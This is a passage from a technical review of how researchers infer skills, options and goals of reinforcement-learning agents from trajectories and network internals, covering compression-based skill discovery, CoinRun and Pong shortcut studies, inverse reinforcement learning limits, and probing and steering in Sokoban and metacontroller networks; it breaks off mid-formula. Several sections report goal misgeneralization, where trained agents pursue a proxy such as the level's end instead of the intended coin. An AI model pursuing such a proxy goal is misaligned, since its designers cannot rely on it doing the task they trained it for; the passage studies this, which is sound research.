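A recovered segment becomes an option only if the agent can tell when it can start and when it should stop. *GORDON* (2026), a system for robot manipulation, makes this easier by treating a task as an ordered series of phases. It splits each demonstration where it detects a transition, trains a reward and a policy for each phase, and switches to the next policy when it detects that the current phase is complete. This works if the phases always occur in the same order.

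HiSD instead trained classifiers to recognise the start and end of each skill, and used the recorded actions to train a policy for it. A higher-level agent then chose among these options to make a wooden pickaxe in Craftax. Within about 30,000 steps, the agent with the HiSD hierarchy learned to make the pickaxe almost every time, while an agent with only single actions never learned the task. Reference labels did not guarantee success in the same experiment. With 300 recordings for training the policies, the agent with separate HiSD skills earned an average reward of 0.74, compared with 0.29 for the agent with separate reference skills. In both cases, individual runs tended either to solve the task or to fail completely.

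The classifiers recognised the starts of skills much better than the ends. For HiSD's skills in Craftax, their F1 score was 0.88 for starts and 0.53 for ends. In Minecraft, the scores were 0.86 and 0.11, so the researchers gave up on learned termination conditions there and mainly let each skill run for up to 64 decisions. The reference skills had the same problem, with a score of 0.09 for ends, so HiSD's clusters are unlikely to be the main cause. The classifiers received only a summary of the current image, and a single Minecraft image may not show that the agent has just finished something.

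## Why trajectories alone do not settle which abstractions an agent has

The same trajectories often fit several sets of skills and several explanations of which object or goal the agent was following. Researchers call this underdetermination, and recording more trajectories of the same kind does not remove it. Even if a segmentation of the trajectories into skills matches its reference labels exactly, the agent may not have used those skills to choose its actions.

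### Three agents that produce the same recordings

Suppose an agent has eight actions, A to H, and researchers record it producing four trajectories equally often: ABCD, ABEF, GHCD and GHEF. At least three kinds of agent would do this:

- An agent with four long skills, one per trajectory, picks one of them at random.
- An agent with four short skills, AB, GH, CD and EF, picks AB or GH and then CD or EF.
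- An agent with no skills picks A or G, always follows A with B and G with H, then picks C or E and finishes with D or F to match.

All three explanations give each trajectory a probability of 1/4. A method that looks for the explanation that makes the observed trajectories most probable therefore cannot choose among the three, however many trajectories it observes.

Most people would pick the short skills because AB and CD appear in more than one trajectory. To justify that choice, they need a reason to prefer one description over another that fits equally well.

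### Choosing skills by compression

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022) propose such a reason in *Learning Options via Compression*, arguing that useful skills capture structure that recurs across trajectories, and that this recurring structure helps to compress them. Their method, LOVE, looks for skills that give the trajectories a short description.

Imagine sending a trajectory to someone who already has the skills. The message only has to name each skill at the point where it starts, since the skill's policy and termination condition supply the rest. The best code spends $-\log_2 p(z)$ bits on a skill that accounts for a share $p(z)$ of all calls. The average message then costs $n_s H[z]$ bits, where $n_s$ is the average number of skill calls per trajectory and the entropy $H[z]$ is the average cost of one call. LOVE solves

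$$\min_\theta \; n_s H[z] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}}(\theta) \le C,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ELBO}}$ is the negative of a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded actions, so the constraint requires the skills to keep reproducing the recordings well.

In the example, the short skills need two calls of 2 bits each, or 4 bits per trajectory. The long skills need one call of 2 bits, and single actions need four calls of 3 bits each, or 12 bits. The long skills therefore score best under the objective, however many recordings there are, as long as the four trajectories stay equally common. Yet Jiang and colleagues list one skill per trajectory among the degenerate solutions they want to avoid.

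The long skills win because the objective does not charge for the skills themselves. The principle behind the method, minimum description length, adds two costs:

$$L(\mathcal{D}) = L(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta) + L(\theta),$$

the length of the message plus the length of the model needed to decode it. LOVE minimises only the message. Jiang and colleagues leave the model's length for future work, and point to evidence that neural networks tend towards simple solutions anyway.

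A simple two-part code shows how much the missing term can matter. Each action stored in the skill library takes 3 bits, enough to pick one of eight actions, and each skill call takes 2 bits. The long skills store 16 actions and the short ones store 8.

| Skills | Library | Each trajectory | Total for 4 trajectories | Total for 100 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four long skills | 48 bits | 2 bits | 56 bits | 248 bits |
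| Four short skills | 24 bits | 4 bits | 40 bits | 424 bits |
| None | 0 bits | 12 bits | 48 bits | 1,200 bits |

With four trajectories, the short skills give the shorter description. The two sets tie at twelve trajectories, and beyond that the long skills give the shorter one. The agent is the same whether we record four trajectories or a hundred, so the switch is due to the amount of data and is not evidence about which skills the agent has.

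A different code reverses the result again. The first skill is always AB or GH, and the second is always CD or EF. A code that uses this regularity needs 1 bit per call for the short skills, which reduces their total for a hundred trajectories to 224 bits. Their total is then 24 bits lower than that of the long skills at every sample size. Both codes are legitimate, and the recordings do not determine which to use.

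In practice, LOVE has some protection against long skills. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Poesia and Solar-Lezama, 2024) points out that the user sets the number of skills in advance. A small set of skills cannot include a separate one for each of thousands of different trajectories, so this limit partly compensates for the missing term.

#### Finding skills in a demonstrator that had none

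Jiang and colleagues compared LOVE with VTA and DDO, two methods that only maximise likelihood, in their own version of the grid world that Kipf and colleagues used for CompILE. All three methods learned to reproduce the 2,000 demonstrations of picking up three objects in order, but they learned very different skills. LOVE had an F1 score of 0.92 for the boundaries between pickups, while the other two had 0.32 because their skills lasted a single action. LOVE's skills also had to last at least three steps during training. Adding that rule to the other methods raised their scores only to 0.36 and 0.35, so most of LOVE's advantage came from compression.

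LOVE's skills are easy to name, since each one goes to an object and picks it up. But the demonstrations came from breadth-first search, which tries sequences of actions, shortest first, until one completes the task, and has no skill for fetching an object. The skills reflect a regularity in the tasks, which all consisted of fetching objects, and LOVE would presumably have learned the same skills if the demonstrator had used options. So even a clean and sensible segmentation is weak evidence about how the demonstrator worked.

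Asking which skills are most useful does not help much either. With the three-step minimum, DDO's skills moved towards objects but stopped at seemingly random places. They still sped up learning about as much as LOVE's on new tasks with three objects, though they did far worse on tasks with five. Li and colleagues proved, for a class of deterministic environments, that skills help less when the solutions are harder to compress. This is a good reason to use compression when building an agent, but an existing agent may not have the skills that would have helped it most.

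### The same data with different random seeds

Underdetermination also appears when researchers run the same discovery method twice. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) reports an example from research conducted between 2018 and 2021. In the tasks, an agent collects wood and stone in a 4-by-4 grid, crafts a handle and a head, and combines the two into a hammer. Agents without options first solved a set of these tasks. The researchers then treated the recorded trajectories as if they came from a hierarchical agent, and searched for the options most likely to have produced them.

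To see what the options did, they ran one search for four options, then trained many new agents to use those options on one task. They selected 100 trajectories, each from a different agent, in which the head was made before the handle. Their option occupancy graph shows how many of these trajectories were in each option at each time step. If the options were all general-purpose, each should account for a similar share of the trajectories at every time step.

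The graph was uneven, with nearly 60 of the trajectories beginning in option 4. Options 1 and 2 usually came next, and each seemed to handle one of two equally short routes. Option 3 appeared mainly towards the end, along with single actions. This is good evidence that separately trained agents came to use the same options in similar ways, although the graph would probably be less tidy without the selection by crafting order.

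When Vereecken and colleagues repeated the search with other random seeds, they got quite different options and very different occupancy graphs. The most common crafting order also changed, though it was still optimal. They call option discovery an "under-constrained problem", because many sets of options fit the demonstrations equally well.

An occupancy graph from a single search holds the set of options fixed and varies the agents that use them, so it tests whether the options have consistent roles. It does not show whether the data favour those options over others. To find that out, researchers have to repeat the search with different seeds. An option that appeared under every seed would be a better candidate for real structure in the recordings, but it still would not be an option the demonstrators had, because these demonstrators had no options.

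### Objects that always move together

The same difficulty arises over which object a behaviour is about. Suppose a robot only ever sees a cup standing on a tray, so that the cup's position is always $x_{\text{cup}} = x_{\text{tray}} + c$ for some constant $c$. Any policy that follows the tray can be rewritten as one that follows the cup:

$$\pi(a \mid x_{\text{tray}}) = \pi(a \mid x_{\text{cup}} - c).$$

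A policy that follows the tray and one that follows the cup take the same actions in every recorded state, so both describe the agent equally well until someone moves one object without the other. Chuck and colleagues moved the Breakout paddle at random to avoid a similar problem.

In Atari Pong, the opponent's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that agents trained on Pong can rely on the opponent's paddle. These agents have one policy and no options, but the internal policy of an option called "return the ball" could rely on the same shortcut.

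Separating the position of the opponent's paddle from that of the ball requires changing the game. *HackAtari* (2024), a set of altered Atari games, does this by writing to the game's memory. In its "lazy enemy" version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays where it last hit the ball until the agent returns the shot. The agent's task is no harder, but the paddle's position no longer indicates where the ball is.

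In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested agents that received the game in different forms. Scores range from −21, when the agent loses every point, to 21, when it wins every point.

| What the agent receives | Ordinary Pong | Opponent's paddle frozen | Opponent's paddle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale image | 21 | −4.4 | No score given |
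| Image with only the objects left in | 21 | 20.0 | 21 |
| White boxes where the objects are | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate layer of boxes for each type | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of the objects' properties | 21 | −21.0 | −20.9 |

All six agents had the same perfect score in ordinary Pong, so nobody could tell from the scores that some of them depended on the opponent's paddle. The agent with the list of properties had the most explicitly object-based input, yet it lost nearly every point in both altered games. So an agent that receives the ball as a separate object may still base its play on something else. The researchers suggest that the agents with image-like inputs did better because their networks favour features that are close together, and the ball is next to the agent's paddle when it bounces.

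The two alterations also gave different results. Agents that received white boxes won every point with the paddle hidden, but their average score was only 11.3 with it frozen, with a range from −2 to 20. Someone who had only hidden the paddle would have concluded that these agents ignored it. Perhaps they follow the ball when it is the only cue but are misled when the paddle gives a conflicting one.

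Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an agent's output, would not have settled the matter. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied them to a strong Pong agent. As the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues report that maps of other agents highlight the ball and both paddles, and warn that this can lead viewers to believe the agent uses all three as a person would.

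### The coin at the end of the level

Two goals can coincide, just as two objects can. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

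Bayes' rule shows why watching the training levels for longer would not have revealed this. Let $R_c$ be a reward for reaching the coin, $R_e$ a reward for reaching the end, and $\tau$ the recorded trajectories. Then

$$\frac{P(R_c \mid \tau)}{P(R_e \mid \tau)} = \frac{P(\tau \mid R_c)}{P(\tau \mid R_e)} \cdot \frac{P(R_c)}{P(R_e)}.$$

In the training levels, the two rewards are the same for every trajectory, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the observer keeps their initial preference. Moving the coin makes the rewards differ, and the agent's behaviour can be evidence for one goal over the other only when they do.

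Even after the coin moves, a baseline is needed to tell whether the agent is seeking it, because an agent heading for the end will run into some coins by accident. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that this small difference could come from the standard agent having learned to avoid monsters and lava.

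"Go to the end of the level" was itself ambiguous, since the agent might have been heading for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. That rules out "go to the wall and stop", but not "get as far as possible from the start", because every level starts on the left. Starting the agent on the right would test the second explanation.

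The agent's training method uses a policy to pick actions and a value estimate to predict future reward. In the wall experiment, the value estimate also didn't match the policy's behavior. The estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to it. Taking the highest-valued state as the agent's goal would suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall, but the policy took it straight through.

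Changing the training data can remove the ambiguity in advance. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduces the original failure and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests agents from over 100 training procedures in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to see whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict which goal it will pursue.

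### Why behaviour does not identify a reward

Calling an option "get the key" is a claim about its goal. Inferring such goals from behaviour is the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer tries to recover an agent's reward from its actions. To do this, the observer has to assume something about how well the agent pursues that reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make this precise. They describe an agent as a reward $R$ together with a planner $p$, which turns a reward into a policy, so that $\pi = p(R)$. Their observer knows $\pi$ completely and can predict every action the agent will take. Even so, every possible reward is compatible with $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs $\pi$ regardless. Three pairs that fit any policy show how bad the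 problem is:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always outputs $\pi$.
- The reward is 1 for whatever action the agent takes and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The reward is −1 for whatever action the agent takes and 0 for all others, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

An agent that runs past the coin might be trying to reach the end of the level, or it might be trying to get the coin and be very bad at it. The second explanation sounds absurd because the agent is good at dodging obstacles, and we assume that competence at one part of the task carries over to another. That assumption does not come from the recordings.

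Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate $\pi$, and the three pairs above contain little more. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so an explanation and its exact opposite are about equally simple. These results hold for reasonable programming languages, though someone could design a language in which a favoured explanation is short. As with the codes for skills, the choice of language adds a preference that does not come from the data.

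Some ambiguities about reward are less serious than the ambiguity between rewards and planners, which can remain even when the observer watches the agent in many environments. Doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged, so no experiment can reveal the scale, but the scale rarely matters for interpretation. If the agent behaves optimally, an observer can distinguish two rewards that agree only in the environments seen so far, like the coin and the end of the level, by testing the agent in new environments.

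*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The agent must observe everything, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. The agents in this section fall well short of these conditions. The Pong agent's loss to a frozen paddle, for example, does not show that its goal was to lose.

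A similar problem arises when inferring an agent's beliefs about its environment. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that the same behaviour can fit many pairings of a world model with a goal. However, if the observer already knows the goal, and the agent performs well under a wide range of changes to its environment, its policy determines a causal model of that environment. This result concerns what an observer can work out from the agent's responses, and the agent might not represent the model internally in any recognisable form.

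*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that nobody can objectively measure whether a system is directed at a goal, either from its behaviour or from its mechanisms. We can interpret options without settling that dispute. For example, anyone can check the prediction that an option will run past the coin if the coin is in the middle, whether or not the option really has a goal.

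### What interventions can separate

The tests that worked in Pong and CoinRun were interventions on the environment. Each one broke a correlation that had held throughout training, so that two descriptions of the agent predicted different behaviour. The same approach could separate the three agents that produced ABCD and the other trajectories. Suppose researchers change the goal partway through ABCD, and the agent notices the change only when it chooses what to do next:

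- If the change comes after A and makes EF the better ending, the agent with long skills still finishes with CD. The agent with short skills finishes AB and then switches to EF, as does the agent with no skills.
- If the change comes after C and makes some action other than D the best next step, the agent with short skills still takes D, while the agent with no skills can switch at once.

The test assumes that a running skill does not respond to the new goal. If an option's policy or termination condition depends on the goal, the agent could change course halfway through a skill and appear to have no skills. Conversely, an agent without skills might take D after C because it always has. The results would therefore be easiest to interpret if only the policy over options received the goal, as in the four-rooms experiment by Harutyunyan and colleagues.

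#### Recolouring an object

People can learn from an intervention that a feature matters and still misidentify the feature. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so its choices seemed to depend more on colour than on shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated this by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They found the same preference for the yellow gem over a red line, but many agents chose the line when it was green.

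The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. An image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is high in both red and green. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line using either grid alone. Against a black background, this makes the following difference:

| Choice | Agent that uses only the red grid | Agent that uses only the green grid |
|---|---|---|
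| Red line or yellow gem | Detects both | Detects only the gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Detects only the gem | Detects both |

An agent that detects both objects can choose the line for its shape, and one that detects only the gem goes to the gem. So "prefers yellow" was a poor description of agents that had no single feature corresponding to yellow. In a direct choice between a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. The strength of an agent's preference for green over red accounted for about 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. This supports the explanation but leaves much of the variation unaccounted for. One agent, for instance, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

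The agents in each of these comparisons differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, just one capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The result of an intervention on one trained agent is therefore weak evidence of how another will behave.

#### When a drop in performance is ambiguous

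If an agent fails after an intervention, it may have been following the wrong object, or it may be unable to cope with the change. One way to tell is to measure whether it still pursues that object. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in a maze game where players collect keys to open chests, and only the chests give a reward. Training levels had many chests and few keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they did not need. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the number of keys an agent carries as a check. Its test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent with more than three keys probably values keys too highly, and is evidently able to move around and collect things.

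Another approach is to make the game easier. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues had more than 120 people each learn one of 15 Atari games and then play an altered version. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, while the artificial agents' scores fell sharply in most of them. In one alteration to Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, all the cars stand still. This does not make the task harder, so an agent that does badly must have relied on something about the moving traffic. The drop in score does not show what that was. It could be the timing of the gaps, the position of one particular car, or a memorised sequence of moves that happened to work.

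To find out, researchers would have to change those things one at a time, and they can only test the alternatives they think of. Even two policies that respond identically to every change might compute their actions differently. Telling them apart requires measuring or altering the network's activations.

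## Evidence from inside the network

Researchers with access to an agent's network can use probes and interventions to find differences that behavioural tests can miss. A probe tests whether they can read a variable, such as the current subgoal, from the network's activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and action. An intervention changes those activations while the agent is running to test whether its behaviour changes as expected.

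A linear probe takes the activations $g$ at one point in the network and computes a score $l_k = w_k^\top g$ for each possible value $k$ of the variable. Researchers fit the weights $w_k$ on examples where they know the right answer, without changing the network. If the probe predicts the variable accurately on new examples, the activations contain information about it that a linear function can extract.

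Successfully decoding information from an agent's activations with a probe doesn't show that the agent uses it. Suppose a probe can predict from a robot's activations whether a lamp is on. The early layers may simply pass on the camera image, in which case the probe itself computes the lamp's state. A second probe trained on the raw image gives a baseline. Even if the network does compute the lamp's state, its later calculations may not depend on it. A probe trained to detect "heading for the desk" may instead detect whether the lamp is on, if the lamp was always on when the robot went to the desk.

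Intervening on the activations addresses these doubts more directly. If adding the probe's "desk" direction to them sends the robot to the desk, that direction affects behaviour. This test also needs a baseline, since a large enough change in any direction will disrupt what the robot does.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game to search through. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board and updates them three times before each move.

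The researchers probed every square for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for its own square, yet it did far better than a probe that received the raw board. The answers, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

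Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one that also solved the level. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the right direction to the start of the long one, so that $g' = g + w_k$ at those squares. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

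| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained vectors clearly gave more control than random ones. But random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely between sets, so a single example of successful steering would have been weak evidence.

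In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network of the same design without probes. They inspected all 96 of its channels, each of which stores one number for every square of the board. In 59 channels, which they called path channels, a high value at a square meant that a box or the agent would later move from that square in a particular direction. To test this label, they erased the values that the path channels carried over from earlier steps, which lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

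Taufeeque and colleagues also compared path channels with probes for changing the agent's next action. For box movements, changing the channels worked 86.3% of the time and changing the activations along the probe's direction worked 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation", because the probes also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the path. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's route at least 90% of the time, but these figures aren't directly comparable, because Bush and colleagues used levels that offered a workable alternative and repeated much of the intervention at every step.

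The path channels let the researchers trace how the weights build a plan. Some weights extend a path by one square at a time, others stop it at walls, and where two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level, as the researchers had predicted from this account. They also found the same kinds of weights in four more networks trained from different random seeds. Few studies of learned options check stability in this way.

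Both studies recover a plan, a set of intended moves for one board. The plan has no termination condition, and the agent can't reuse it in another level. "Push this box to that target" would be a natural option, and many of the routes fit that description, but neither study tests whether the network treats a whole route as a unit.

### Subgoals in a network that predicts actions

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, by Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google (2025), describes something closer to an option. The team trained networks on recordings of other agents to predict the next action, much as a language model predicts the next word, and also the next observation. The recordings contained no rewards and no labels for what the agents were trying to do.

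The agents had to visit coloured squares in a set order, and visiting the wrong colour ended the episode. One environment was a 7-by-7 grid with eight colours in four fixed pairs. Colour 0 was always followed by colour 1, for example, and each pair counted as one subgoal. The recordings covered 16 sequences of three pairs. In the other environment, a simulated four-legged body called the ant moved on a smaller board with four colours, each of which was a subgoal. The ant's actions were the forces at its eight joints.

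#### Reading and steering the subgoal with labels

In the grid world, linear probes predicted the current subgoal at each time step with about 30% accuracy from the early layers and about 50% from around the middle of the network. Guessing among four subgoals would give about 25%. Some errors are unavoidable, because an agent that has just set off to the right could be heading for any of several colours. The probes assigned a higher probability to the correct subgoal as the agent got closer to it.

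The researchers next tested whether they could choose the subgoal. Their controller changes the activations $e_{t,l}$ at time $t$ and layer $l$ by

$$e_{t,l} \leftarrow e_{t,l} + U_t\, e_{t,l},$$

where $U_t$ is a matrix. The activations in question are the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. Kobayashi and colleagues trained one matrix per subgoal, using the true labels and keeping the original network fixed. They then switched the matrices on by hand in the order a new task required. In the grid world, the new task was twice as long as any in the recordings. In the ant environment, it included a move from colour 0 directly to colour 1, which never occurred in training. With the right matrices in the right order, the networks solved these tasks at a high rate.

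The controllers worked best in the middle of the network, although probes could still read the subgoal near the output. This may be because the later layers turn the subgoal into an action, so a change near the output comes after most of that conversion. Researchers therefore can't determine where to intervene just by finding where a variable is easiest to read.

The longer the base network had trained on predicting actions, the better its controllers generally handled the new tasks. This suggests that the controllers relied on structure the network had already learned, and makes it less likely that training them taught the network something new.

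#### Finding the controllers without labels

The main contribution of the paper is a second network, the metacontroller, which has to discover such controllers for itself. At each time step:

1. An encoder proposes a code $\tilde z_t$ of eight numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$ and variance $\Sigma_t$. During training, the encoder also receives a summary of the whole trajectory, including the future.
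2. A switching unit outputs $\beta_t$, a number between 0 and 1, using only the present and the past.
3. The metacontroller moves the previous code some or all of the way towards the proposal: $z_t = z_{t-1} + \beta_t \odot (\tilde z_t - z_{t-1})$, where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication.
4. A decoder turns $z_t$ into the matrix $U_t$, which changes the base network's activations as before.

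If $\beta_t = 0$, the old code stays, and if $\beta_t = 1$, the new one replaces it. The encoder needs future steps as input because the first steps towards a red square and a green one may be identical, and only the later ones show which square the agent was going to.

Training minimises

$$\sum_t \left[-\ln p(a_t \mid o_{1:t}, z_{1:t}) + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)\right].$$

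The first term is the error in predicting the recorded actions $a_t$ from the observations $o_{1:t}$ and the codes. The second penalises the information in the encoder's proposals, and is zero only when they are pure noise. When $\beta_t$ is zero, the proposal has no effect, so the encoder can propose noise without increasing the prediction error. It has to incur the penalty only when a new code takes over, which probably explains why the metacontroller learned to switch rarely even though the formula doesn't penalise switching directly.

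After training, $\beta_t$ was nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the switches coincided with changes of subgoal. Kobayashi and colleagues call this segmentation essentially perfect and illustrate it with three trajectories from each environment. A boundary score over the whole dataset, like the one used for CompILE, would be stronger evidence.

In the grid world, the metacontroller switched after each pair of colours. Nothing in the recordings required it to separate colour 0 from colour 1, although a person watching the agent would probably count each colour as a separate goal.

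The result has most of the parts of an option. The steered network acts as the internal policy while the code stays fixed, and the switching unit acts as a learned termination condition. Only the initiation set is missing, because any code can start in any state. The subgoal is the option's purpose, such as reaching the blue square.

To test whether a code keeps its meaning, the researchers collected codes that were active when the ant reached a given colour, then inserted them 30 steps into episodes with new layouts. The ant reached the intended colour 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the codes. For the move from colour 0 to colour 1, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes therefore keep some meaning in new layouts, but a label such as "go to blue" would be wrong more often than right. The codes came from random sampling, and some may have been active when the ant reached blue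 by accident, so choosing them more carefully might improve the results.

#### Frozen and jointly trained networks

In the experiments so far, the base network's weights were frozen while the metacontroller learned. The researchers repeated the training with the same objective but let both networks learn. For most values of $\alpha$, the metacontroller then switched only once, at the start. This is the familiar bad segmentation in which a whole trajectory becomes one skill.

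A likely explanation is that a base network still being trained can learn to follow a code for the entire sequence of subgoals, so one switch is enough. A frozen network can't learn such a code, so if it already represents one subgoal at a time, the metacontroller has to keep supplying the next one.

The test behind this contrast is a rate-distortion analysis, which measures how much each extra bit of information improves the predictions. The rate is the information cost in the formula above, and the distortion is the error in predicting actions. Training minimises distortion plus $\alpha$ times rate, so changing $\alpha$ changes how expensive information is. Some invented numbers show how the two cases can differ:

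| Solution | Rate | Distortion, frozen network | Distortion, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch at the start | 2 | 10 | 6.2 |
| A switch at each subgoal | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Many extra details in the codes | 8 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

With the frozen network, switching at each subgoal gives the lowest total for any $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 4. Joint training narrows this range to between 0.1 and 0.2, because switching once at the start does almost as well with less information.

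Kobayashi and colleagues trained metacontrollers at seven values of $\alpha$, with ten random seeds for each. With the frozen network, there was a point where slightly more information sharply reduced the prediction error, and the metacontrollers at that point switched at the subgoals. This pattern disappeared with joint training, and the contrast appeared in both environments. In the ant environment, the jointly trained network also started from the pretrained weights, so pretraining alone wasn't enough to preserve the pattern.

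This is better evidence than a good segmentation alone, because many segmentations can fit the same trajectories, and here evidence from the frozen network supports one of them. But the finding is about the network that learned to predict the behaviour, not the agents that produced it. The grid-world recordings came from a program that computes shortest paths. The agent that controlled the ant received the correct direction for every square, so it could have followed those directions without representing any colour as a goal.

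For the rate-distortion test, the researchers picked one pretrained network at random, because the curves differ between networks and combining the curves would have hidden the pattern. They also judged by hand whether the switches matched the subgoals. Another network might favour different units. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, a 2026 method that extracts a small state machine from a robot's trajectories, produced different abstractions with different network backbones.

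A larger experiment used ten pretrained networks, with three metacontrollers for each. A new policy learned to choose codes through reinforcement learning, with a reward only for completing the whole sequence. Each code stayed active until the switching unit ended it. This approach learned the long tasks, while four alternatives did not learn them within a million episodes: ordinary reinforcement learning on single actions, a version of CompILE, a metacontroller forced to switch at every step, and joint training. The codes are therefore useful with more than one base network. However, the researchers chose $\alpha$ and other settings by how well this final stage worked, so the task reward had some influence on which codes they used, even though the subgoal labels did not.

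The environments also suited the method unusually well. The researchers built every task as a chain of separate subgoals, which matches the objective's treatment of each new code as independent of the last. They also knew the subgoals in advance, so they could check the switches against them. No definitive list of subgoals exists for Minecraft or a real kitchen. The base network learned useful representations even from noisy demonstrations, but the metacontroller learned better codes as the demonstrations came closer to optimal behaviour, so the researchers trained it on demonstrations without noise. The networks had only six or eight layers, each 256 numbers wide. Kobayashi and colleagues say that the size of their method's advantage needs careful interpretation because the setting was so controlled, and they leave larger models to future work.

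### Options extracted from ordinary policies

Another approach is to decompose a trained policy and look for options among its parts. Alikhasi and Lelis (2024) did this in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, using small networks that had each learned a single task without options.

The method relies on a common kind of artificial neuron, the ReLU, which outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input through otherwise. It is therefore either off or on. Once we fix which neurons are on, the rest of the calculation is a simple linear formula. In the paper's example, the output is $\sigma(-A_1 + A_2 + 1)$, where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are two hidden neurons and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. If the first neuron is on, with $A_1 = 2x_1 + x_2 + 1$, and the second is off, the output becomes

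$$\sigma(-(2x_1 + x_2 + 1) + 0 + 1) = \sigma(-2x_1 - x_2).$$

Each such formula is a sub-policy, a simpler policy contained in the original one. The method can fix each neuron on, fix it off or leave it free, so a network with $d$ hidden neurons has $3^d$ sub-policies. Two neurons give 9 sub-policies and 32 give almost two quadrillion, so the researchers kept their networks small.

They turned each sub-policy into options by running it for a set number of steps, and tried every length up to that of the longest recorded solution. To choose among these candidates, they estimated how long an agent choosing at random would take to reproduce a known solution. For a solution of $T$ steps, this is

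$$L = T \times (|A| + |\Omega|)^{M},$$

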